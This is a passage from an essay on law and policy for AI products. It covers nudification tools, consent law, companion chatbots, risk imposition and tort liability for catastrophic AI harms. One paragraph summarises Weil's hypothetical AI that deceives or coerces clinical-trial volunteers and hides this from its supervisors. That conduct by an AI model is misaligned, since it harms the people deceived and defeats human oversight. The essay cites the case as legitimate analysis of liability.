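The government also argued that realistic fakes would make it harder to convict people who had real images, since they could claim that theirs were fake. The Court refused to let it ban lawful images in order to catch unlawful ones. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, noting that no defendant had yet won an acquittal this way, but he thought a narrower law might be valid if technology ever made the defence work. Image generators have improved so much since 2002 that his reservation now looks more important.

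The protection in *Ashcroft* is limited. Obscene images remain illegal in the United States. The Court also left in place the law's provision on altered photographs of real, identifiable children, because nobody had challenged it, and suggested that such pictures were closer to real child pornography. The same reasoning counts against nudification tools, because a fake nude of a schoolteacher harms her when her pupils share it, whether or not anyone who sees it commits a further crime.

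The ruling matters most for generators of images that show no real child. Section 72 covers these generators because its definition includes certain pornographic images of children that aren't photographs. An American law that copied it might therefore be partly invalid. It would also raise the question, which the Court didn't have to answer in *Ashcroft*, of whether software that produces images has the same protection as the images. Ferguson thought the case against Rytr raised a similar problem, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate the inputs of speech.

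### General-purpose and openly released models

The law treats a tool built for wrongdoing more harshly partly because banning it takes nothing from honest people, as with Mill's example of a poison bought only for murder. The tool's maker has also joined in the wrong, so it is fair to attribute the users' crimes to him. And nobody has to forecast how many people will misuse a tool designed for misuse. The commissioners in the Rytr case disagreed on all these points because they disagreed about whether the tool had any real legitimate use.

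But a test based on purpose can miss most of the harm. Suppose a nudification app has 40,000 users, all of whom make fake nudes of people they know. A general image model has 100 million users, and one in 1,000 of them does the same. That is 100,000 people, two and a half times as many as use the app. The general model's developer would still be safe under the Betamax test, because the model has extensive lawful uses. Almost any general-purpose model would pass, however many people its users had harmed.

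Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* avoids this problem by making liability depend partly on what precautions the supplier took. The section isn't limited to products labelled as nudification apps, although UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) summarises the Act as banning those. A court has to consider "all the circumstances", which could include a general model's record of producing such images and the developer's failure to do anything about it. If the court decides that the tool is covered, the developer has to prove that it took all reasonable steps. This seems to me a better rule than the Betamax test for a product with mixed uses, because it keeps the lawful uses and puts the burden on the party best able to reduce the harm.

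Precautions are much harder for a developer who publishes a model's files for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, check the images and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A developer who publishes the files can act only beforehand, perhaps by removing nude photographs from the training data, and users may be able to undo its safeguards. The Act doesn't specify whether such steps are enough. If a court held that keeping the files private was also a reasonable step, section 99 would come close to banning the open release of capable image models. If the court disagreed, people who wanted to make fake nudes could turn to openly released models.

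Section 72 is easier to apply. A developer who publishes a general image model has probably not made it "for use for" creating child abuse images. Someone who adapts the model to produce them commits the offence, as does anyone who knowingly keeps or shares the adapted version. The operator of a website where people exchange model files avoids liability if they didn't know what a file was and remove it promptly on finding out.

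Ferguson's knowledge test perversely favors developers who know less about their users. A company that monitors its customers may learn that one of them is a criminal, and it becomes liable if it keeps serving him. A developer who publishes the files learns nothing about who downloads them, and so looks innocent in every individual case.

The answer may depend on whether the law treats each copy or the whole release as an act of supply. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Suppose one in 10,000 people who want the flaw-finding model is a criminal. A developer who sells it to one customer at a time can honestly believe that each sale is very unlikely to help a hacker. If the developer instead publishes the files and 50,000 people download them, the chance that at least one is a criminal is over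 99%. The proportion of criminals is the same, but the developer has supplied everyone in a single act, knowing that someone will almost certainly misuse the model.

Simester and von Hirsch could reply that knowing this about a crowd is different from joining in any one person's crime, just as car makers don't join in drunk driving by knowing that some of their customers will do it. If they are right, a legislature that wants to restrict open release would do better to follow Duff and Marshall and write specific rules, for example on what a developer must test for and remove before publishing. It could then punish the developer for breaking those rules without treating her as a party to what strangers do with the files.

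## Consent to dangerous activities, and people who did not consent

The UK's defence for suppliers of nudification tools depends on the precautions they take against generating images of people who have not consented. Two fake nudes could look identical, but only the one made without the subject's consent would count against the supplier. Consent makes the same difference in surgery, tattooing and boxing. It also affects the case for banning AI systems, because some people choose to take the risks of AI while others have no say.

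The general rule, *volenti non fit injuria*, is that nobody wrongs a person who consents. Saunders explains in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* that consent removes the wrong but not the harm, so a boxer with a broken nose is worse off even though his opponent has not wronged him. Feinberg defines harm as requiring a wrong, so his harm principle does not cover the broken nose. A ban meant to protect an AI system's willing users therefore needs a different justification from one meant to protect everyone else.

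### When a choice is voluntary enough

Feinberg set out his test of consent in *Harm to Self* (1986), a later volume of the work that began with *Harm to Others*. A choice is perfectly voluntary if a competent adult makes it without threats, manipulation, ignorance or mistake, and while she is not exhausted, drunk, enraged or in a hurry. Hardly any real choices meet all these conditions, so Feinberg asked whether a choice is voluntary enough for what is at stake, and he raised the standard as the possible harm becomes more serious, more likely or harder to reverse. For example, a surgeon should not accept a woman's consent to donate a kidney after she has drunk two glasses of wine, even though she could still choose a film.

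This is soft paternalism, the view that the state may stop someone from hurting herself if her choice isn't voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism, which Feinberg rejected, overrides even a fully voluntary choice because it is bad for the person who made it. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because an official who thinks a choice is stupid can claim that nobody in her right mind would make it, and then treat the choice as proof of an unsound mind. Feinberg accepted that a very strange choice is grounds for suspicion, but he thought the person must have a chance to answer that suspicion.

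Saunders builds a similar idea into the harm principle. He thinks Mill should have written "non-consensual harm", whoever suffers it, instead of "harm to others". Mill already protected conduct that affects other people if they freely consent to it. He also let an official seize the man on the unsafe bridge, who endangers only himself. That case is an awkward exception to the principle as usually worded, but it follows directly from Saunders's version, because a man who doesn't know about a danger has not consented to it.

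The difference matters when someone endangers himself by mistake. Suppose a hobbyist trains his own flaw-finding model without realising that it may wipe his hard drive. He threatens nobody else, so under the usual wording the state has no reason to stop him. Under Saunders's wording, the state has a reason to stop him until he learns of the risk, after which he may carry on.

### Injuries that people agree to

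English criminal law limits the use of consent as a defence. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld by three votes to two the convictions of five men who had injured others in private during sadomasochistic sex. The participants had agreed to everything, and The Conversation's *BDSM* reports that they had taken great care to keep the activities safe. The Lords held that consent is no defence to wounding, or to causing any injury that is more than trifling, unless there is a good reason for the injury, and that sexual pleasure was not a good reason.

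Tan (1993), in *Law Report*, gives three policy reasons for the decision: protecting society against "a cult of violence", the possible corruption of young men, and the danger of serious injury. Only the danger of serious injury was clearly a risk to the participants, and none of the injuries in the case was really serious. Lord Mustill, who dissented, thought the state had too little reason to interfere in private morality. He said the ordinary law could punish those responsible if an encounter caused grave injury. In effect, he would have had the law intervene between consenting adults only after serious harm occurred, while the majority treated the risk of worse injury as a reason to intervene beforehand.

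In *R v BM* (2018), the Court of Appeal applied *Brown* to a tattooist in Wolverhampton who had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple and split a third customer's tongue, all without anaesthetic. The prosecution accepted that the customers had consented. The tattooist argued that these procedures were a natural extension of tattooing and piercing, which are lawful. The court replied that he had performed surgery without medical reasons or qualifications. A cosmetic surgeon would have met the patient at least twice, looked for signs of mental illness and allowed a two-week cooling-off period. The man who lost his ear could lawfully have cut it off himself, but his autonomy did not extend to "involving another in what would otherwise be a crime". The tattooist later pleaded guilty and received a 40-month sentence, according to Kingsley Napley's *Tongue splitting, ear removal and branding*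 (2019).

*BM* is easier to defend than *Brown*, because even the dissenting judges in *Brown* would not have accepted consent as a defence to really serious injury. But the Court of Appeal conceded that the exceptions follow no clear principle. In 1996 it had decided that a man's branding of his wife's buttocks, with her consent, was not a matter for the criminal courts. The Conversation's *Body modification* criticises *BM* for leaving people unsure which other procedures are illegal.

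Parliament wrote part of this case law into section 71 of the *Domestic Abuse Act 2021* after public anger at men who claimed that women had died in consensual "rough sex". Under the section, consent to serious harm for sexual gratification is no defence to the main offences of causing injury, and serious harm includes the lesser injuries in *Brown*. BJCL's *Rejecting The 'Rough Sex' Defence* points out that the section largely codifies what judges had already decided. *Reacting to Rough Sex* (2022) suggests that campaigners celebrated it mostly for its symbolic effect.

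Section 70 of the same Act makes strangling someone a crime even if it causes no injury, with a maximum sentence of five years, but consent is a defence. The defence fails if the person suffers serious harm and whoever strangled them intended it or was reckless about it. When a couple knowingly take the risk, the one who does the strangling therefore commits an offence, and can go to prison, only if serious harm results.

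### Consenting to a risk of infection

Mohammed Dica knew he had HIV when he had unprotected sex with two women, who were both later found to have the virus. They disputed his claim that he had told them. The trial judge ruled that it made no difference, because after *Brown* nobody could consent to such serious harm. In *R v Dica* (2004), the Court of Appeal rejected this and ordered a retrial. It held that agreeing to sex isn't the same as agreeing to the risk of infection, so a man who conceals his condition and recklessly infects his partner can be guilty. If she knows about the risk and accepts it, her consent is a defence unless he means to infect her.

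The court distinguished people who seek an injury from those who accept "the risk - not the certainty" of one. It gave the example of a Roman Catholic couple, one of whom has HIV, whose consciences forbid contraception. A criminal law against taking the risk would make them choose between their sexual relationship and their faith. The court also thought it odd to single out sex when a parent may kiss a child who has a serious contagious illness. Section 71 preserves this part of *Dica* with an exception for a partner who knew or believed the other person was infected.

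During sex, an adult can validly consent to a 1-in-100 chance of lifelong illness but not to a certain cut that heals in a week, even though the chance of illness is much worse on average. The distinction therefore does not depend on expected harm, and seems to depend more on what people are trying to do to each other. If so, adults could validly consent to the risk of most injuries from AI products, since developers rarely intend them, and the consent of a well-informed adult could often protect a developer from punishment for harming her.

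*R v Konzani* (2005) set a stricter test for informed consent. Konzani infected three women with HIV without telling them he had it, though some of their evidence suggested they knew that unprotected sex was risky. The Court of Appeal held that they had run a risk without consenting to it, and upheld his ten-year sentence. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Intentional or Reckless Sexual Transmission of Infection* explains that consenting to the risk means knowing about it, consciously thinking about it and deciding to take it. A person can learn of a partner's infection from someone else, or by visiting the partner in hospital during treatment.

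Weait, in *Knowledge, Autonomy and Consent*, calls the court's distinction faulty logic. A person who agrees to unprotected sex with someone whose HIV status she doesn't know has arguably accepted the risk. Weait worries that the ruling encourages people to leave responsibility for their health to their partners, contrary to most HIV prevention campaigns. He also thinks the court misunderstood autonomy, because the defence of consent exists to protect the accused from unjustified punishment rather than to enhance the freedom of the person he infected.

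Weait is right that people can accept a risk without knowing its exact size. But Konzani's partners knew only about the risk of sex with a man who might have HIV. Konzani knew that he had it, and that their risk was therefore greater, and he could have told them. The ruling is easier to defend on this narrower ground, which would leave room for consent when neither person knows more than the other.

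### Why the law sometimes overrides consent

Boxing is the hardest case to fit consistently within these rules. Boxers may try to knock each other unconscious and sometimes cause very serious injuries, but the law protects them if the fight is a properly organised sport. Lord Mustill thought no intellectually satisfying explanation was possible. In *BM* the Court of Appeal could suggest only that most exceptions either bring some social benefit or cover activities that it would seem unreasonable to prosecute.

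| Activity between consenting adults | Is the injury intended? | Does consent protect the person who causes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Organised boxing | Yes | Yes |
| Duel or street fight | Yes | No |
| Sadomasochistic wounding | Yes | No |
| Tongue splitting by a tattooist | Yes | No |
| Sex that risks passing on HIV | No | Yes, if the partner knows of the risk and accepts it |
| Supplying heroin that the buyer injects | No | Not from a charge of supplying it |

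A duel differs from a boxing match partly because the fighters may be trying to kill. They may also have consented under social pressure. Where gentlemen fought duels, a man who refused a challenge could lose his reputation, so some who accepted would have preferred not to fight. A ban gave them an honourable excuse to refuse. This is a good argument for overriding consent that people give only because others expect it, but it doesn't apply to most of the people in *Brown* or *BM*, who wanted what happened.

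Drug law prohibits supply without holding the supplier responsible for everything that follows. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The user was a competent adult who had made a free and informed choice, so in law Kennedy had not caused his death. Kennedy was still guilty of supplying the drug. A legislature could likewise forbid the sale of an AI product without holding the seller responsible for each adult's decision to use it.

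The most common reason for overriding consent is that it may be defective. In *BM* the court accepted that not everyone who wants a forked tongue is mentally ill, but thought that many customers would be vulnerable. Saunders accepts that a broad ban can be justified if the authorities can't tell genuine consent from defective consent and the harm is grave enough. But often they don't have to guess. The surgeon's repeated meetings and cooling-off period test whether a patient really wants the operation, and those who do can still have it. A blanket ban is harder to defend where a similar procedure would work.

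Supporters of a ban also point to costs for third parties, such as paying for hospital treatment of an infected wound. These costs do harm others, but the same argument would count against boxing, skiing and fried food. A tax or compulsory insurance could recover the money without a ban. The argument is stronger when third parties suffer harm that money can't easily repair, as when a drug user's children go without care.

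Appeals to the public interest are the least satisfactory, because they can cover both measurable danger and disgust. A court that says it is protecting society from a cult of violence ought to explain why televised boxing doesn't contribute to one. The judges in *BM* made a better version of the argument. They thought Parliament should decide whether an activity has enough social value to deserve a new exception, because it could investigate the question properly and a criminal trial was a bad place to settle it. That is sensible, but it leaves people guilty of an offence unless Parliament acts.

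### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. An adult who spends her evenings with one may lose sleep, money or friends, but she is mainly risking her own interests. A ban for her own good would need hard paternalism if her choice were voluntary, and soft paternalism if it weren't. (Her family may have complaints too, as in Mill's case of the drinker who neglects his children.)

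The distinction in *Konzani* between running a risk and consenting to it is a useful guide to whether a chatbot user has consented. Suppose a company's own tests show that one heavy user in fifty becomes seriously depressed, but the company doesn't publish the result. A user who has read that chatbots can be bad for people is running a risk without knowing what the company knows. If the company publishes the finding and she carries on, she has a much better claim to be left alone. Her consent also becomes less reliable over time if the chatbot makes her dependent on it, because she may be unable to stop using something she freely chose to start, especially if the designers wanted that.

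California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, deals with several of these defects without banning the product. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is AI. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users at risk to crisis services. The protocol must cover adults as well as children, which makes sense on Feinberg's account, because someone in a suicidal crisis may not be choosing voluntarily and can't undo the choice. The law does less about dependence. Legislators removed an early provision that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using the product.

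The law is stricter when the operator knows that the user is a minor. By default, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Saunders's version of the harm principle supports special rules for children, because if they can't give valid consent, any harm to them is non-consensual. He doesn't think there is a single age at which children become able to consent. A fourteen-year-old can decide what to eat but may not be able to make more serious decisions, and using a chatbot for homework is a less serious decision than using one as a simulated lover.

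SB 243's three-hourly reminders are a weak protection if a child cannot consent to the relationship. Critics can point to Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of talking to a companion chatbot and who agreed in January 2026 to settle her lawsuit against its makers. In 2025 California's legislature also passed AB 1064, which would have barred children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. Whether such a ban would have been wrong depends on how much good the products do children, and consent can't settle that question. SB 243's rules for minors are also weak because they apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, and an operator who never asks about age may not know.

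China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 went further than SB 243 in several ways. It would have required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companionship service, a reminder for any user after two continuous hours, and a human operator to take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. It would also have forbidden companies from making addiction or replacing social contact a design goal. That provision addresses manipulation directly, which a warning can't do if the user keeps coming back anyway.

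However, a guardian's consent isn't the child's own. Parents can agree to a child's operation because they are supposed to judge what is good for her, they have a doctor's advice, and they can see the result. But they can't easily follow thousands of private messages. Their permission is some evidence that a responsible person has considered the risk, but weaker evidence that the risk is acceptable, so it makes sense to also limit the product.

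Rules that protect children and vulnerable adults can also restrict other people's choices. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the Chinese rules approached. If a company finds it cheaper to withdraw a service than to check users' ages and moods, a rule intended to improve consent works like a deployment ban, even for adults who wanted the service.

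### People who never chose the risk

The same argument about consent does not apply to the catastrophic risks of frontier models. In the invented example of the biology model, a laboratory chooses to buy the model and a developer chooses to sell it, but the people who might die in an epidemic have not agreed to that risk. Many have never used the product. Using a chatbot to plan a holiday does not mean accepting the risk of a pandemic, and it falls far short of the test for consent in *Konzani*.

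Requiring actual consent from everyone put at risk would be unworkable. Hayenhjelm and Wolff's *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012) calls this the problem of paralysis. Almost everything we do puts someone else at some risk, so a right against all such risks would forbid driving, building and perhaps leaving the house with a cold. Permitting every risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms would avoid paralysis, but it would allow a developer to endanger one group of people for the profit of another. Philosophers have therefore looked for a substitute for actual consent.

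Hypothetical consent is the consent people would give if asked. It works well for an unconscious patient in an emergency, because the surgeon can't ask her, waiting would harm her, and the operation is for her benefit. None of these conditions clearly holds for a frontier model. Governments can ask at least some of the people exposed to the risk, delay may do them little harm, and much of the benefit may go to others. It is also hard to say what eight billion people would agree to, since some would accept a small risk of disaster for a cure for cancer and others would refuse any such gamble.

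Contractualists ask what people could reasonably refuse, which avoids guessing what they would say. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. With risk, it is unclear whether to consider people's complaints before or after they know who will be hurt.

Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) describes a case in which a million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, and afterwards each of them would have a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. But beforehand, a parent who cared only about her own child would choose the second vaccine,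 and Frick thinks we may choose it for all of them. He would judge the case differently if we already knew which 1,000 children would die, because the low average risk would be no comfort to them.

His argument could justify some AI risks. The biology model's £20 million of expected harm a year comes to a quarter of a penny for each of the world's eight billion people. If its £60 million of benefits reached everyone equally, each person would gain three-quarters of a penny, so nobody would have much of a complaint beforehand.

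But the vaccine comparison has two weaknesses. Every child gets the vaccine and would die without it, whereas the biology model's benefits go mainly to laboratories and their customers, and most of the people it puts at risk were not in danger without it. The comparison also looks only at each person's chances, which misses what is special about a catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies gives each person the same risk as the certain deaths of 8,000 people chosen at random from the world's population. Many people think the possible end of humanity is worse, but on this test no individual has a stronger complaint about it.

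Imposing a risk would be easier to justify if the people exposed to it also benefited. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, proposed in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, because most of us endanger other people by driving and benefit from being able to travel. Frontier AI is more one-sided, because a few companies create the risk and a farmer who never uses their models can't endanger them in return. She might still benefit from cheaper medicine, but the developer would have to show that such benefits are likely to reach her. Saunders also suggests that people may be entitled to refuse benefits as well as harms. If he is right, a developer can't justify endangering someone by giving her a benefit she never wanted.

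A democratic vote has the advantage that people are asked. The 2025 superintelligence statement made "strong public buy-in" one of its conditions for lifting a proposed prohibition. A vote still exposes the minority to a risk they voted against, so it isn't individual consent, but we accept this for many other public risks, such as nuclear power. A vote is fairer if opponents had a proper chance to persuade the majority, if everyone faces the same risk, and if a later vote can reverse the decision. Reversal is impossible if the model kills the voters, and hard if anyone can download the model's files.

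A national vote also excludes people in other countries. An epidemic that starts with a model released in California could kill people in Nairobi, who have no vote in the United States. Children and future generations have no vote anywhere. An international agreement could include more of the people at risk, although many governments that would sign it don't answer to their own citizens. A national vote to allow the model can therefore show that the public at home accepts the danger, but the developer needs another justification for exposing everyone else to it.

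## Liability after harm as an alternative to prohibition

The law can make a developer pay the people its system harms, even though nobody can get eight billion people to agree to the risk beforehand. A developer that expects to pay will work out for itself which precautions are worthwhile, and will drop a project if the likely damages exceed the profit. The state might then not need a ban. But this works only if the developer expects to pay, and it has little reason to expect that for the worst harms.

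### Shavell's four factors

The standard economic comparison of liability and regulation is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell identified four factors that can favour either liability or rules set beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it, whether the victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

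Private parties often know more than officials do about the risks they create. In an example from Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a regulator has little idea how likely a particular backyard tree is to fall on the neighbour's garage, so it has to set the same standard for everyone, which is too strict for safe people and too lax for dangerous ones. But regulators may know more when a risk takes medical or ecological expertise to assess. AI is a mixed case, since a developer knows its own model best but a government may know more about who is trying to make biological weapons.

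Few of the debt chatbot's 200,000 victims would sue over a £600 loss, and some would never realise that the advice was bad. If one in ten sues and wins, the developer pays £12 million for £120 million of harm. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents* that courts could correct for this by dividing the damages by the chance that the injurer has to pay, which would give each successful claimant here £6,000.

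Liability costs nothing to run until someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to pay inspectors every year. But each claim is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs average a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

In Shavell's mathematical model, a party decides how much to spend on care. The best amount for society is the one that minimises

cost of care + (chance of an accident × harm)

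but the party minimises

cost of care + (chance of an accident × chance of being sued × the harm or the party's assets, whichever is smaller)

The two are the same if victims always sue and the party can always pay. Otherwise the party spends too little on care.

Shavell illustrates this with parties who could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range. If the regulator relies on a single rule, the best one makes everybody spend $86.12 on care. Whether that is better than liability depends on the parties' assets and the chance that victims sue:

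| Each party's assets | Chance of being sued | Better if used alone | Best minimum spending on care if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, the best policy is to use both liability and a required minimum. The minimum can be lower because the more dangerous parties, fearing lawsuits, will spend more than the rule requires. In the last case, liability is too weak to make anyone do more than the minimum, so it adds nothing.

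The effect of liability also depends on what victims have to prove. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that both rules can produce the right amount of care, but that negligence gives a company no reason to do less of something that is dangerous even when done carefully. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil writes in an online summary of his work, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (tort law is the law under which people sue for injuries), that under current US law a claimant can't win by arguing that a reasonable company would not have built the system at all. Negligence is therefore a poor substitute for a ban on a model that no known precaution makes safe. Strict liability could discourage a company from releasing such a model by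 making it unprofitable, as long as the company could pay the damages.

### A trillion dollars of damage and a $10 billion company

Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and releasing its new model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so even if its victims are certain to sue and win, it expects to pay only $10 million (0.001 × $10 billion). Liability therefore gives it only 1% of the incentive to be careful that it would have if it had to pay for all the damage.

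If a $50 million security upgrade would halve the risk, it would save the public $500 million in expected harm. It would save the developer only $5 million in expected damages, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

The usual remedies do little to close the gap:

| Situation | What the developer expects to pay | Share of the $1 billion expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Victims are certain to sue | $10 million | 1% |
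| There is only a 50% chance that they sue | $5 million | 0.5% |
| There is a 50% chance that they sue, and courts double the damages | $5 million | 0.5% |
| Victims are certain to sue, and the developer has $100 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| Victims are certain to sue, and the developer has $10 billion plus $100 billion of fairly priced insurance | $110 million | 11% |

Doubling the damages has no effect because the developer is already bankrupt. For the same reason, liability gives it no more incentive to avoid killing everyone than to avoid causing $10 billion of damage. Its executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival, which the model leaves out. A company worth $1 trillion would in theory have the full incentive, but much of its market value reflects expected future profits, which might not survive the disaster.

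Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof". Shavell lists several responses, including safety regulation, criminal penalties and minimum asset requirements for anyone who carries on the activity. Each either applies before the harm or puts something other than the company's money at risk.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that nearly happened

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter the worst outcomes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. He proposes charging developers for the risk of those scenarios earlier, when their systems have caused smaller harms that they can pay for.

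In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) describes an AI system that is running a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 of them very ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But the failure also shows that the system was willing to deceive people, and its developer could not have been confident that it would do so only in a drug trial. If a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion, and Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages for each of the 100 injured participants.

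The participants have suffered real injuries, so they avoid the problem of suing over a risk alone, but two other legal obstacles remain. American courts normally award punitive damages only against someone who acted maliciously or recklessly, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. They are also reluctant to award punitive damages that are a high multiple of ordinary damages, and here the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but that legislatures are more likely to do so. With a statute, developers would also know about the liability before they release anything, when it can still affect what they do.

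A harder problem is how a jury would arrive at 0.2%. If two juries' estimates differed 200-fold, as the outbreak forecasters' did, one could award $2 billion and the other $10 million. Weil replies that regulators have to guess too, and that a jury has better evidence because it has seen how the system failed. But a regulator can revise a rule as evidence comes in, whereas a jury has to set a single sum that could bankrupt a company.

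The proposal also depends on small failures being fairly common. Weil's example leaves out the chance that the clinical trial would go wrong. In the earlier example, the developer has $10 billion and its release has an expected harm of $1 billion. If a smaller failure is certain to come first, a $1 billion award is enough. If the chance of such a failure is one in four, the award has to be $4 billion for the developer to expect to pay $1 billion. At one in ten, it has to be $10 billion, which is everything the developer owns. If smaller failures are rarer still, the developer can't pay a large enough award.

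Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if developers expect few warnings of this kind. Developers might also eliminate the small failures while leaving the large risk in place, for example by training a system never to deceive trial volunteers without making it more honest in general. Weil calls this a potential problem in the comments on his summary, and would link punitive damages to how much the cheapest precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the chance of the catastrophe. That is sensible in principle, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

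### Compulsory insurance

Damages don't deter a developer that wrongly believes its system is safe. Weil therefore proposes requiring liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy its model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford, or if investors put up enough money for it to do without one. Deployment would then depend on the judgment of someone more cautious than the developer, and the developer would start paying for the risk as soon as it deployed the model.

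Insurance can also weaken incentives, because a company with full cover loses nothing by being careless. Shavell explains that insurers can avoid this problem if they can observe how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, they will typically offer only partial cover, so that the company still has something to lose. An AI insurer would therefore need access to the developer's tests and security arrangements. Even then, it would have no record of past catastrophes to base premiums on, and it couldn't pay a $1 trillion claim.

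Weil calls compulsory insurance a hybrid of liability and regulation. It is close to a licence issued by insurers instead of the government. If no insurer will cover a model and its developer can't raise the money, the developer is not allowed to deploy it, even though nobody has been hurt. Requiring $1 trillion of cover would in effect ban the model, so a legislature would need the same justification for that requirement as for any other ban.

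The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes US nuclear operators buy liability insurance but caps how much they can owe, which leaves the public to bear the largest losses. Weil thinks a similar cap would be a mistake for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but he thinks no rule short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could ensure that frontier AI is safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear even the largest losses. He was still defending strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in a February 2026 Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

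Weil admits that some dangers would still need other measures. Foreign developers may be beyond the reach of American courts, and a company may be unable to protect its model from a hostile government's hackers. A developer might also openly release a model that helps rivals catch up, which could push another company into releasing something unsafe. No court would hold the first developer responsible for that, so Weil thinks some direct regulation of open release may be justified.

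### What liability does now

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death is the best-known test of liability for harm caused by a chatbot. She sued Character.AI, which ran the chatbot, and Google in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including the claim that the chatbot was a defective product. The parties settled in January 2026, and the terms are not public.

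By Shavell's factors, this case was well suited to liability. There was a record of the conversations, Garcia had every reason to sue, and Google could pay. But because the case settled, no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death or what a careful company would have done. Other developers learned that they may have to pay for a death like this one, but not which precautions would protect them from a claim.

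Illinois considered a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Senate Bill 3444, 2026), that would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

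To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its tests. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models.

The shield would cover the harms for which liability is already weakest. The $10 billion developer expects to pay $10 million for its trillion-dollar risk, and under the bill it could expect to pay nothing if it was merely careless. If a model acting by itself seriously injured 99 people, they could sue its developer for negligence, but if it injured 100, the threshold would, oddly, bar all of them from doing so.

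Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) offer a respectable argument for some liability shields in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of a mistaken judgment discourages companies from useful activity. If the activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, the state may do better to find out in advance how risky companies are, set safety standards, and reduce or remove liability for those that comply. But this requires the state to set a standard that reflects the risk, and under the Illinois bill a developer could qualify for the shield by following a protocol it had written itself. In Shavell's model, a minimum standard works well alongside liability because the threat of a lawsuit makes dangerous companies exceed it.

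OpenAI supported the bill at first. Anthropic, a rival developer, opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that in May OpenAI told the state senate that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for other reasons. The last action in the Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3444* (2026) was on 22 May, when the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee.

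Illinois instead passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that the bill requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors, from 2028. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million. Legislators amended the bill to make clear that it gives private citizens no new right to sue.

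### People whom risk regulation does not compensate

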